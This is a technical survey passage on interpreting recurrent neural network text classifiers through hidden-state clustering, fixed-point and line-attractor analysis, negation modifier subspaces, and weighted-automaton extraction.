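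Kolen's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) compared clusters of hidden states with the states of known automata for 1,950 trained networks. For regular languages, which a finite automaton can recognise, more accurate networks had clusters that matched the automaton's states better. The correlation between accuracy and mismatch was −0.80, which would be hard to explain if training had no effect on the clusters. A standard clustering method, allowed eight clusters for each automaton state, matched the states perfectly in 58% of these networks. For context-free languages, which include nested brackets, the match was perfect in only 2.6% of networks, and accuracy was unrelated to the match. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the match would be even worse for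 natural language, but there is no true automaton for natural language to compare the clusters with.

Other studies have also used untrained networks as controls. Christiansen and Chater (1999), in *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance*, analysed hidden states before and after training and found some useful organisation even before training. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) compares trained and untrained models of spoken language. None of these controls used Elman's 29 words, however. Sorting by the latest symbol explains why the occurrences of "dragon" lie together, but not why "dragon" lies near "monster". It is an open question how much of the closeness between different words random weights would reproduce on Elman's sentences.

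### RNNVis and the expected response

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, average changes of state instead of states. Their program, RNNVis, displays what a trained network's hidden units respond to. The method starts from the fact that, if h₀ is zero, the final state is the sum of all the changes along the way. A classifier that scores class i by the dot product of a vector uᵢ with the final state h_T therefore satisfies

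exp(uᵢ · h_T) = exp(uᵢ · Δh₁) × exp(uᵢ · Δh₂) × … × exp(uᵢ · Δh_T)

where Δhₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. Each word contributes one factor to the class's score before the scores are converted into probabilities. Because the change depends on the state before the word as well, RNNVis averages it over all n_w occurrences of the word w:

s(w) = (1/n_w) Σ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)

Ming and colleagues call this vector the expected response to w. Its j-th entry is the average change in hidden unit j. For an LSTM, they use the cell state instead of the hidden state because the cell state holds the long-term memory. The program describes a unit by listing the words to which it has the largest expected responses, positive or negative.

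A list for every unit would be too much to read, so RNNVis also groups words and units together. It treats them as the two sides of a network of links, with s(w)ⱼ as the strength of the link between word w and unit j. Spectral co-clustering then divides both sides at once, pairing each group of words with the group of units most closely linked to it. RNNVis shows the words as word clouds and the units as blocks of coloured squares.

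#### Two case studies

For the first case study, Ming and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next word of the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English text. In a two-layer LSTM with 200 units per layer, the method put "with", "for", "by" and "as" in one group and "would", "could", "should" and "will" in another. A third group mixed adjectives with determiners and possessives such as "her" and "its". Two of the cell's units responded strongly to verbs like "buy" and "sell", one with positive values and the other with negative ones.

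Ming and colleagues argue that these similarities come from how the network updates its state and not from the input vectors alone. The averages don't separate the two, because words with similar input vectors might cause similar changes for that reason. The study also compared trained networks only with each other, so it doesn't show how many of the groups would appear in an untrained network. Some might, since words such as prepositions appear in similar contexts in English regardless of what the network has learned.

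The second network, a GRU with 50 units, classified 20,000 Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and got 88.6% of the test reviews right. When the words were split into two groups, "love", "awesome" and "helpful" were in one and "never" and "not" were in the other. An expert using the program suspected a fault because "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display, although both occur in the reviews. The data turned out to contain about three positive reviews for every negative one. After Ming and colleagues balanced the data by repeating negative reviews and retrained the network, "bad", "worst" and "rude" appeared in the negative group.

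This is the best evidence in the study that the groups can be useful, since they led to the discovery of a defect in the training data. Accuracy also rose to 91.9%, but this can be compared with the earlier figure only if the test reviews stayed the same. Repeating reviews before splitting the data could also have put copies of the same review in both the training and test sets.

To evaluate the program, Ming and colleagues interviewed four experts, two of them graduate students. The experts explored the GRUs from before and after the balancing and guessed which performed better. All four chose correctly and said that the second network captured more of the obviously negative words. Four people guessing at random would all be right one time in sixteen, so this is weak evidence. It is also evidence only that the display helps people pick a better network. Nobody tested whether two words in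 the same group could replace each other in a review without changing its label.

### Averaging states or averaging changes

The average state after a word equals the average state before it plus the expected response. Elman's method therefore includes everything the preceding words left in the state, while RNNVis subtracts the average state before the word. This subtraction fully answers Plate's objection only if the network keeps its old state intact.

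Consider a network whose state is a single number, with the update hₜ = ahₜ₋₁ + v_w. The constant a is the share of the old state that the network keeps. Let "the" and "a" both have v_w = 0, so that they have the same function and a perfect measure would put them at distance zero. Suppose the average state is 0.8 before "the" and 0.2 before "a", because the two words occur in different kinds of sentence. The average states after the two words then differ by 0.6 × a, and the average changes in state differ by 0.6 × (1 − a), ignoring the sign.

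| Share of the old state kept | Gap between average states | Gap between average changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Averaging changes is much better when the network keeps most of its state, as an LSTM's cell can, and much worse when the network forgets quickly, because the change after a word is then mostly the old state disappearing. This may partly explain why Ming and colleagues found far stronger expected responses in a plain recurrent network than in an LSTM.

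Gated networks add a further complication because the share of the previous hidden state they keep varies with the word and the state. In one of the Yelp examples, the GRU's response to "though" was more strongly negative after "I love the food" than after "The staff is not helpful". A single expected response for "though" would average the two. When two words are compared, collecting more text would not correct their averages for differences in context, but applying both words to the same starting states would.

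## Measuring how each word moves the hidden state

Applying two words to the same starting state removes the differences in context that distort averages. An investigator can then compare the words' deflections, which are the changes in the hidden state when the network reads each word. In most states, though, the network would drift even without a word, and the deflection includes this drift. Researchers who study recurrent networks as dynamical systems avoid this problem by starting from states that barely drift.

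### Fixed points

A fixed point is a state h* that the update leaves unchanged when the input is a vector of zeros:

h* = F(h*, 0)

The zero vector serves as a word with no content. If the network processes the word w from a state h* that the zero vector leaves unchanged, the whole change in the hidden state, F(h*, x_w) − h*, comes from w. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) also tried the average of all the word vectors as the neutral input and got the same results, because the average was almost zero.

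No simple formula gives the fixed points of a trained LSTM or GRU, so a program has to search for them. It measures how fast a state h drifts with

q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of hidden units and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The program starts from a state that the network visited while processing real text. It then adjusts that state in small steps to make q smaller, leaving the network's weights alone. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted every point with q below 10⁻⁸, so their "fixed points" include states that drift very slowly.

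### The lasting effect of one word

Close to a fixed point, a linear formula approximates the update:

hₜ − h* ≈ J_rec (hₜ₋₁ − h*) + J_inp xₜ

J_rec and J_inp are Jacobians, which are tables of rates of change. The entry in row i and column j of the recurrent Jacobian J_rec is the rate at which unit i of the new state changes with unit j of the old state. In the input Jacobian J_inp, it is the rate at which unit i of the new state changes with coordinate j of the word's vector. Both Jacobians depend on the fixed point at which the program computes them.

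If the state is at h* when the word arrives, the deflection is about J_inp x. Each later step multiplies it by J_rec, so after k more steps the word's remaining effect is J_rec^k J_inp x. To see what survives, split the deflection into the eigenvectors of J_rec. A right eigenvector r_a is a direction that J_rec only rescales, by a factor λ_a called its eigenvalue. The matching left eigenvector l_a, through its dot product with the deflection, gives the amount of r_a in it. Then

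J_rec^k J_inp x = Σ λ_a^k r_a (l_a · J_inp x)

with one term for each eigenvector. A term with |λ_a| below 1 fades, and its time constant 1/|ln |λ_a|| is the number of steps it takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. That is 1.4 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.5, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999. If λ₁ is very close to 1 and the other eigenvalues are well below it, all the other terms soon disappear and the lasting effect of the word is

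r₁ (l₁ · J_inp x)

The vector r₁ is the same for every word. Words differ only in the number l₁ · J_inp x, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the input projection.

An invented network with two hidden units shows how much this can change a comparison. The rows of its J_rec are (1, 0.4) and (0, 0.2), so the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.2. The right and left eigenvectors for the eigenvalue 1 are r₁ = (1, 0) and l₁ = (1, 0.5).

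| Word | Deflection | One step later | Two steps later | Lasting effect | Input projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0) | (0.30, 0) | (0.30, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 |
| B | (0, 0.60) | (0.24, 0.12) | (0.29, 0.02) | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 |
| C | (−0.30, 0.60) | (−0.06, 0.12) | (−0.01, 0.02) | (0, 0) | 0 |

B's deflection is closer to C's (a distance of 0.30) than to A's (0.67). But A and B end up with exactly the same effect, while C has no lasting effect even though its deflection is the largest of the three. Comparing immediate changes, such as the expected responses in RNNVis, would therefore incorrectly match B with C instead of A.

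The input projection also avoids much of the problem of arbitrary bases. Its size depends on the scaling of r₁, but multiplying it by w · r₁, where w is the readout vector of a two-class network, gives the lasting change in the logit, which is the same in every basis.

### Counting along a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this analysis to networks that label reviews as positive or negative. They trained four designs: the LSTM, the GRU, the update gate RNN (a simpler relative of the GRU with one gate) and the "vanilla" recurrent network, which has no gates. They trained each design on three datasets: 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each design, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points.

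In the LSTM trained on Yelp, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe in most detail, these points lay along a single curve that ran in the direction of the readout vector. Dynamical systems theory calls this a line attractor. A state off the line quickly returns to it, and a state on the line stays there until a word moves it. When they started the network from states it had visited and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its hidden states. The states of an untrained LSTM on the same reviews varied in many more directions, so training produced this simplicity. Elman's tree of words could not support the same conclusion about his network.

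The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review is about 175 words long, so very few directions can carry information from the beginning of a review to its end.

They then computed input projections for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. At fixed points all along the line, the projections were near zero for neutral words and much larger, with opposite signs, for positive and negative words. The direction r₁ also ran along the line, as expected if "amazing" moves the state towards one end and "horrible" towards the other. On this account, the network mostly keeps a running count of positive and negative words.

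Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose the words by their weights in a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up one number for each word and ignores word order. The separation therefore shows that the network and the classifier agree about words with strong weights. It provides little evidence about words with moderate weights, where a disagreement would be more interesting.

The linear approximation is good over one step but poor over many. Its error over one step was around 10% of the length of the state vector, so if a word changes the state by a fifth of its length, the error is half the size of that change. The errors accumulate over a whole review, and the linearised LSTM classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only around 3% worse than the LSTM, so the problem is the approximation, not linear models in general.

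A line of exact fixed points would be surprising in any trained network. According to *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), most changes to the update rule, even tiny ones, destroy such a line but leave a band of slow states in its place, which fits what the searches find.

There may also be more than one slow direction. In *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, Naiman and Azencot (2021) trained a GRU on IMDB reviews and, instead of linearising around separate points, fitted one matrix to predict each hidden state from the previous one. Four of its eigenvalues had a magnitude above 0.99. They link two of the corresponding components to positive words, two to negative words, and a faster component to phrases such as "not bad". Their results are consistent with a few slow directions dominating, though the analysis used a batch of only 64 reviews. But if positive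 and negative evidence have separate directions, a single input projection per word leaves out part of the word's effect.

### Topics and the corners of a simplex

A news classifier has more than two classes, so its hidden states need more than one dimension. In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on AG News, a collection of news descriptions labelled world, sports, business or science and technology. In a GRU trained on three of these classes, the hidden states filled a rough triangle, and each corner lay in the direction of one class's readout vector. The slow points filled a similar triangle. Most words hardly moved the state, but "football" moved it strongly towards the sports corner. The size of this move was roughly the same wherever the state was in the triangle, which suggests that word order mattered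 little.

One might have expected three classes to need three dimensions, one for each class's total. The reason they need only two is the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. A word that adds 2 to the sports logit and 0 to the other two therefore has the same effect on the probabilities as one that adds 4/3 to sports and −2/3 to each of the others. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, and N classes have N − 1 independent differences.

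If the classes are equally distinct, the result is a regular simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Aitken and colleagues confirmed the pattern for up to ten classes using invented languages with one evidence word per class and one neutral word. By the same reasoning, Wei and colleagues' seven-topic classifier would represent evidence in six dimensions.

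Other kinds of label produce other shapes:

| Labels | Shape of the slow points | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Line | 1 |
| N unrelated topics | Simplex | N − 1 |
| One to five stars | Flat sheet | 2 |
| Two emotions, each present or absent | Square | 2 |

For star ratings, the two dimensions correspond roughly to how positive a word is and how intense it is. "Horrible" has a different effect from several instances of "poor", and "okay" is evidence for three stars instead of having no effect.

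#### Word counts predict the shape

Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes without looking at a network. They counted how often each word occurred in the training texts of each class, then applied latent semantic analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in these counts. For three news topics it found two directions, and the positions of the classes matched those of the network's readout vectors. It also found two directions for star ratings from one to five.

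The counts also help explain what happens when training penalises large weights. A strong penalty flattened the tetrahedron for the four AG News classes into a square. In 26 of 30 networks, sports was opposite business, and in the other four it was opposite science and technology. Of all pairs of classes, sports and business had the most negatively correlated evidence (−0.81), followed by sports and science (−0.61).

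Much of a word's task meaning may therefore come from how often it appeared with each class in the training data. If "exercise" occurs mostly in health titles and "sports" mostly in sport titles, anyone with the training data can predict that a network will treat them differently, so class counts are a natural baseline for a contrastive explanation. A method that finds these two words far apart describes the network correctly, but it adds to what the counts show only if it also finds word pairs for which the counts predict the network's behavior incorrectly.

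However, the evidence for this covers only the overall geometry, meaning the number of dimensions and the arrangement of the classes. It doesn't establish that each word's deflection matches its counts. Rare words are the most likely exceptions, because a word that occurs three times has unreliable counts, and a network that starts from pre-built vectors might treat it like its neighbours in the embedding.

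#### A newer test on spoken commands

In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) found that the N − 1 rule poorly predicted how many dimensions their networks used. They trained small networks on SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant commands in seven balanced classes, such as asking for the weather or playing music. The rule predicts six dimensions, but with 20 hidden units, a GRU and a vanilla network used four and an LSTM used five, and the number changed with the size of the network. Sentences still moved the state outwards to one cluster per class, and the readout vectors still pointed at the clusters.

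They also found a handful of separate fixed points instead of a continuous sheet. One GRU had three stable points and four saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. The search method may explain part of the difference from the earlier studies. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues defined q with a factor of ½ where Maheswaranathan and colleagues used 1/N, and both accepted points with q below 10⁻⁸. For a network with 256 units, the older definition allows states that drift about eleven times faster. Aitken and colleagues had noticed that drift was slowest near the corners of their triangle, so a stricter search there might also have returned only a few separate points. The length of the texts could matter too, since a network processing a command as short as "Play twenties on Groove Shark" has little need to keep evidence unchanged for long.

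Their second dataset, ATIS, consists of questions about air travel, and almost three quarters of them belong to one class. The common classes formed clear clusters, but most of the rare ones merged into a single dense region. The network never correctly predicted a class about meals, which had six training examples. In a network like this, words typical of two rare classes could have similar deflections, and so appear similar in meaning, simply because the network had too little data to learn to separate the classes.

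### Words that change other words

Word counts alone cannot explain why "not bad" is praise. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words in each Yelp test review and found that a GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, to about the level of a bag-of-words model. So the network uses word order, but it keeps most of its accuracy without it.

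The linear approximation around one fixed point cannot capture such effects, because it adds up the contributions of separate words, and "bad" contributes the same amount whatever precedes it. To negate the next word, "not" has to change how the network responds to that word, which means changing the input Jacobian.

To see how this might happen, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first trained a network on an invented language. The language had words worth −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, an intensifier that doubled the value of the next word, and a negator that flipped the signs of the next four. The network again kept track of the total by moving its state along a line. Both modifiers moved the state sideways, off the line, into regions where the same word had a different effect. The state returned to the line one word after an intensifier and four words after a negator.

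#### Finding the modifiers

They then searched for modifiers in the Yelp network without deciding in advance which words to look for. Starting from a point h* on the line, they applied a word to get the state h_mod = F(h*, x_mod), and measured the change in the input Jacobian:

ΔJ_inp = J_inp(h_mod) − J_inp(h*)

The size of this change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They computed it for the 10,000 most common words and kept those above 0.1, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Most words changed the Jacobian very little. Those above the threshold included "not", "never" and "definitely", as expected, but also "two", "poisoning" and "worst". The measure captures any change in sensitivity, so a word with a large value isn't necessarily a modifier in the grammatical sense.

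A large change also doesn't say what the modifier does. For that, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo defined a number for each pair of a modifier and a following word x:

barcode(x) = w · ΔJ_inp x

The barcode of a modifier lists one value for each of 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words. The value for a word x is approximately the change in the logit when x follows the modifier, minus the change when x is on its own. If "great" raises the logit by 1.0 on its own and lowers it by 0.2 after "not", the value for "great" in the barcode of "not" is −1.2.

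The barcode of "the" was close to zero throughout. "Extremely" had positive values for positive words and negative values for negative ones, so it strengthened both. "Not" had the opposite pattern. A barcode describes a part of a word's task meaning that its input projection leaves out. A pure modifier moves the state only sideways, so its input projection is zero, just like that of "the". Comparing words only by the class probabilities right after them would also miss the difference between a pure modifier and "the", because a sideways move need not change those probabilities.

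#### Two directions and their time scales

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the state that followed each modifier and looked for the directions in which these states varied, excluding the direction of the line. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation. In the plane formed by these two directions, negators lay on one side and intensifiers on the other.

The two directions had similar barcodes but different time constants, averaging 2.6 tokens for one and 4.3 for the other. "Zero" and "five" moved the state only along the faster direction, which makes sense because in reviews they mainly modify the very next word, "stars". "Not" often modifies a word two or three positions later, as in "not a very good meal".

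The change in the Jacobian was itself simple. A formula with the state's position along a few modifier directions, each multiplied by a fixed matrix, reproduced most of it:

J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ ((h_mod − h*) · m_p) A_p

Here m_p is a modifier direction, and the matrix A_p describes how moving in that direction changes the response to every word. One such term captured 83% of the variation across modifiers, two captured 96% and three captured 98%. As the state returns to the line, the dot product shrinks and the modification wears off.

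#### The position of a word

The same network gave extra weight to words at both ends of a review. The first words counted for more because the network's initial state was off the line, in a position much like the one after "extremely". Sentiment words also had a strong immediate effect that settled to a lower level over about 50 tokens, and the review ended before the effect of its last words could settle.

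This matters for news titles, which are only a few words long. An effect with a time constant of 4.3 tokens still has 39% of its strength four words later. If the news classifier has similar time constants, then in "exercise helps her age swimmingly" even the short-lived effects of "exercise" are present when the network assigns a label. The input projection keeps only the slowest term, on the assumption that the others have faded. For a title, it would be better to keep the whole sum over eigenvectors and set k to the number of remaining words.

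### Checking the account against behaviour

This description of the hidden states could be accurate even if the modifier directions had no effect on the labels. To test whether they did, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed those directions while the network was running. After every word, they subtracted the hidden state's component in the modifier subspace, using three directions instead of two, and let the network continue from the result.

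Removing the subspace made the network treat "This movie is not awesome. I don't like it." almost like the same review without its negations, but left its response to plain sentiment words intact. Over the whole test set, removing the subspace lowered accuracy about as much as shuffling the words did. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

This is good evidence that the network uses these directions to handle context, but the random control is weaker than it looks. The GRU has at least 194 dimensions, so three random directions contain on average less than 2% of the squared length of any state, and removing them would do little harm however the network worked. Removing three other directions in which the states vary just as much would have been a harder test.

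They also applied the method to the initial state alone, removing its component in the two-dimensional modifier plane. Test accuracy fell by 0.17%, or 68 reviews, while removing a random plane did not change it. When they added 50 blank tokens to the end of every review, so that the effects of the last words had time to settle, the network classified 20 fewer reviews correctly. The effects at the beginning and end of a review are real but contribute very little to accuracy.

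#### Rebuilding the classifier from the explanation

If the account is right, a much simpler model based on it should do nearly as well as the network. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 400 modifiers to a bag-of-words model. Each modifier switches on extra weights for the words that follow it, and its influence decays exponentially with distance. They fitted the weights and decay rates to the training reviews.

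| Model | Accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% |
| With modifiers that rescale the ordinary word weights | 94.76% |
| With modifiers that have word weights of their own | 95.40% |
| With special weights for the start and end as well | 95.63% |
| GRU | 95.84% |

The full model closes about 90% of the gap between the bag of words and the GRU. That gap is only 2.27 percentage points, so the bag of words alone already scores nearly as well as the GRU. On IMDB, the full model scored 90.75%, higher than the GRU's 89.63% but lower than the LSTM's 91.59%.

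Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the two models work the same way, because they could make mistakes on different reviews. The simple model does show that word counts and short-range modifiers are enough to achieve nearly all of the GRU's performance on this task. A better way to compare word meanings would be to replace a word in the same reviews and see whether both models' outputs change by the same amount.

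#### Negation in transformers

Recent work on transformers uses a similar intervention. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) averages the changes that negation causes in a model's internal state to get a single direction. Removing that direction from the state at the last token of a negated prompt restored the answer to the original prompt in up to 48.6% of cases. However, *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that attention in Llama-3.1-8B carries information about "not" directly to the last token, instead of through a recurrent state.

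### Networks that solve the task differently

The line attractor is still the standard account of recurrent sentiment classifiers, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites it as such. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found one in almost every network they trained. The exception was the vanilla network, which on Yelp had an unstable oscillation in its hidden states and no clear modifier subspace. Its accuracy was 92.96%, lower than that of a bag-of-words model, and shuffling the words hardly changed it.

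Agreement among the other designs could mean that the task requires this solution, or only that ordinary training tends to find it. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, offer evidence for the second explanation, using tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and has to keep a running total of the signal the cue selects. All the networks trained in the usual way kept the total on lines of slow points, whatever their initial weights. Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks with a penalty for hidden activity that could be used to predict the earlier networks' activity. The new networks also learned the task, but they kept the total in a constantly changing pattern of activity instead of on slow points.

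Nobody has reported a text classifier of this kind, and ordinary training may never produce one. The input projection would be meaningless for such a network, because it would have no resting state from which to measure a word's effect. Before using the input projection to compare words, an investigator should therefore check that the slow points exist and that the states from real text stay near them, though a substitution test doesn't require this check.

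## Turning a trained network into a weighted automaton

An investigator can also compare words without searching for slow points, by building a weighted automaton that imitates the network. Unlike an LSTM, the automaton has one transition matrix for each word. How closely it imitates the network depends on how the investigator builds it.

### Learning by queries

One family of methods builds on L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown finite automaton. L* keeps a table whose rows are string prefixes and whose columns are suffixes. To fill in an entry, it joins the prefix to the suffix and tests whether the unknown automaton accepts the resulting string. It treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state. For every prefix u in the table and every symbol σ, L* checks whether the row for uσ matches an existing row. If it doesn't, L* adds uσ to the table as a new prefix.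 Once every extension matches a row, the table defines a complete automaton. L* then requires a test of whether this automaton is equivalent to the unknown one. If it isn't, the test must supply a string on which they differ, which L* uses to extend the table.

In the weighted version, the entries are numbers, and an extension adds a row only if that row is not a weighted sum of existing rows.

If the unknown machine is a recurrent network, we can easily fill in the table by running the network on each string. Checking equivalence is hard because there are infinitely many strings to compare. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav approximated this check by training classifiers to divide the network's hidden states into regions, one for each state of the automaton. Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*,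 extended the idea to weighted automata. They fitted a function that predicts the automaton's state vector from the network's hidden state, and used it to decide which strings to test next. On networks trained to imitate random automata, with outputs between 0 and 1, the extracted automata had a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

These methods become slow as the alphabet grows, because L* has to extend every opening with every symbol. For networks trained on random ten-state automata, one version of Okudono and colleagues' program took 338 seconds on average with 4 symbols and 5,311 seconds with 10. With 15 symbols it reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds. Wei and colleagues' news titles contain 20,317 different words, so with only ten openings in its table, L* would have to check 203,170 extensions, each with every ending.

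Most of these strings would also be unlike any real title. Okudono and colleagues trained some networks on data that left out certain patterns. For these networks, a narrow search for counterexamples gave more accurate automata than a wide one. The researchers suggest that a network behaves unpredictably on patterns missing from its training data, so testing it on them makes the automaton worse. Almost every possible string of words contains such patterns.

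### Learning from recorded runs

The alternative is to run the network on real text and summarise how its hidden state changes. In *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang, Du and colleagues record the hidden state before and after each word and sort these states into clusters, each of which becomes an abstract state of the automaton. For each word, they count how often it took the network from each cluster to each other cluster. The counting work depends on the length of the text, not on the number of possible strings.

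Zhang and colleagues compared this method with a weighted version of L* by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav on ten benchmark languages with 4 to 60 symbols. The automata from clustering agreed with the network on 75% of test strings on average, compared with 59% for L*, and took 54 seconds to extract, compared with 427. They also tried L* on news titles and online comments, but could not run it on vocabularies that large.

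#### Choosing the number of states

Clustering programs usually require the number of clusters in advance. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the network's outputs. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into t equal intervals and describe each output by its k most probable classes, in order, with the interval that each probability falls in. They set the number of clusters to the number of different descriptions in the data. For the news titles they set k to 2 and t to 1. With only one interval, a description is the top two classes in order. Seven topics allow 7 × 6 = 42 such pairs, and the automaton in their news example has 42 states.

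That example follows the title "recipes for health roasted leeks". These are the figures for the three states that "health" affects most:

| State | Probability before "health" | Chance of moving to q₁ | Chance of moving to q₂ | Probability after "health" | Main labels in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.00 | US 47%, business 30% |
| q₁ | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.54 | US 40%, business 29%, health 25% |
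| q₂ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | health 94%, business 3% |

The probability of q₁ after "health" is 0.89 × 0.56 + 0.03 × 0.17, or 0.50, plus about 0.04 from the 39 states that the table leaves out, for a total of about 0.54. The same calculation for q₂ gives 0.40 plus about 0.04, or about 0.44. The probability of the health label from these two states is 0.54 × 0.25 + 0.44 × 0.94, or about 0.55.

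To retain more context, Zhang and colleagues also tried combining each state with the one before it. On the benchmark languages this raised average agreement from 75% to 83%. They don't report testing this on words, where it would cause a problem because 42 clusters can form up to 1,764 pairs and most words occur too rarely to appear in more than a few of them.

#### Borrowing from synonyms

Even with 42 states, the automaton often reaches a state in which the training data contain no example of the next word. Zhang and colleagues fill the gap with a synonym. They take all the words that do occur in that state, find the one whose embedding vector is closest to the missing word's, and use its row of transition probabilities. This worked much better than treating every next state as equally likely:

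| Data | What they clustered | Agreement with synonyms | Agreement with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | Hidden states | 77% | 50% |
| News titles | Output probabilities | 75% | 56% |
| Wikipedia comments | Hidden states | 86% | 77% |
| Wikipedia comments | Output probabilities | 83% | 77% |

Finding the synonyms is slow. It raised the total time for the news titles from 8 seconds to 256.

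Borrowing a synonym's row would also bias a contrastive explanation. The borrowed row is evidence about the synonym, not the word itself, and it makes words that are close in the embedding look alike in the automaton. If the investigator then compares the automaton with a similar embedding, some of the agreement will come from the borrowed rows.

### The procedure of Wei and colleagues

The automaton used for the contrastive word pairs comes from a simpler procedure, which Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) introduced in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*. The procedure uses only the network's outputs. A program runs the LSTM on every training title and records the seven class probabilities after each word.

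The k-means algorithm then groups these lists into K clusters. It starts with K centres, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each cluster becomes an abstract state, and an extra initial state represents the network before it reads the first word. Wei and colleagues used 40 clusters for the news titles.

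Next, the program counts transitions. For each word w, the entry T_w[i, j] is the number of times that w took the network from state i to state j. Dividing each row by its total gives the transition matrix:

E_w[i, j] = T_w[i, j] / Σₖ T_w[i, k]

As in any weighted automaton, the output for a title w₁w₂…wₙ is a matrix product

I · E_{w₁} · E_{w₂} · … · E_{wₙ} · F

The row vector I puts all the probability on the initial state. Multiplying it by the first word's matrix gives the probability of each state after that word, and this is repeated for each remaining word in the title. Row i of F is the centre of cluster i, a list of seven class probabilities. Multiplying by F therefore averages these lists, weighted by the probability of each state.

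A transition probability of 0.75 means that w took three quarters of a cluster's outputs to one cluster and the rest elsewhere. The network is deterministic, so the split arises because the original cluster contains outputs from different hidden states.

#### What clustering by output merges

K-means puts two moments in the same state if their outputs are similar, even if the same next word would lead to different outputs. In the small automaton from earlier, clustering by label would merge the states "none" and "some" and make the effect of "hospital" look unpredictable. The same error could affect the states that follow modifiers such as "not".

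Recurrent networks can learn a stricter rule. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. They extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data, treating nearly identical hidden states as one. The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate state for every training sequence, and then states began to merge. Once the automaton was finite, the network answered correctly at every sequence length they tested, up to 10,000, although it had trained on sequences of at most 10.

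All 103,460 pairs of states that merged required the same answers after every possible continuation, as Van Rossem and Saxe's theory predicts. The theory also predicts that states merge only with enough training data and small initial weights, and that some equivalent states will stay separate. The final automaton had many more than the two states that the task needs, and a standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to two. Grouping states by their current outputs can also remove these duplicates, but it can merge states that the network has to keep separate. News classification is much less regular than counting ones, so it isn't clear how much a news classifier's hidden states merge in this way.

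One way to repair a bad cluster is to split it. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extract automata that rewrite strings, such as "run" into "runs". They cluster hidden states with k-means and look for conflicts, where one symbol leads from the same cluster to different destinations or outputs. If more than one of these transitions is common enough, they train a classifier to divide the cluster. Wei and colleagues instead keep such conflicts as probabilities. Splitting needs many examples of the same symbol in the same cluster. Ginn and colleagues' symbols are mostly characters and grammatical tags, which occur often enough, but few words in the news titles do.

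Ginn and colleagues also chose plain Elman networks over LSTMs, because an LSTM's next hidden state depends on its cell state as well as its current hidden state. Wei and colleagues' method uses neither vector, so it can treat two very different internal states as the same if they produce similar class probabilities.

### Missing rows

If a word never occurs in state i, row i of its count matrix contains only zeros, and dividing by the row's total is impossible. Wei and colleagues call this a missing row. They estimate how common the problem is from Zipf's law, according to which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. In a text of N words with a vocabulary of m, the i-th most common word then occurs about

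tᵢ ≈ N / (i · ln m)

times, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m is approximately ln m. The word in the middle of the ranking has i = m/2, so it occurs about 2N / (m ln m) times. For the news titles, N is 205,927 and m is 20,317. This gives 411,854 / 201,500, or about 2.04.

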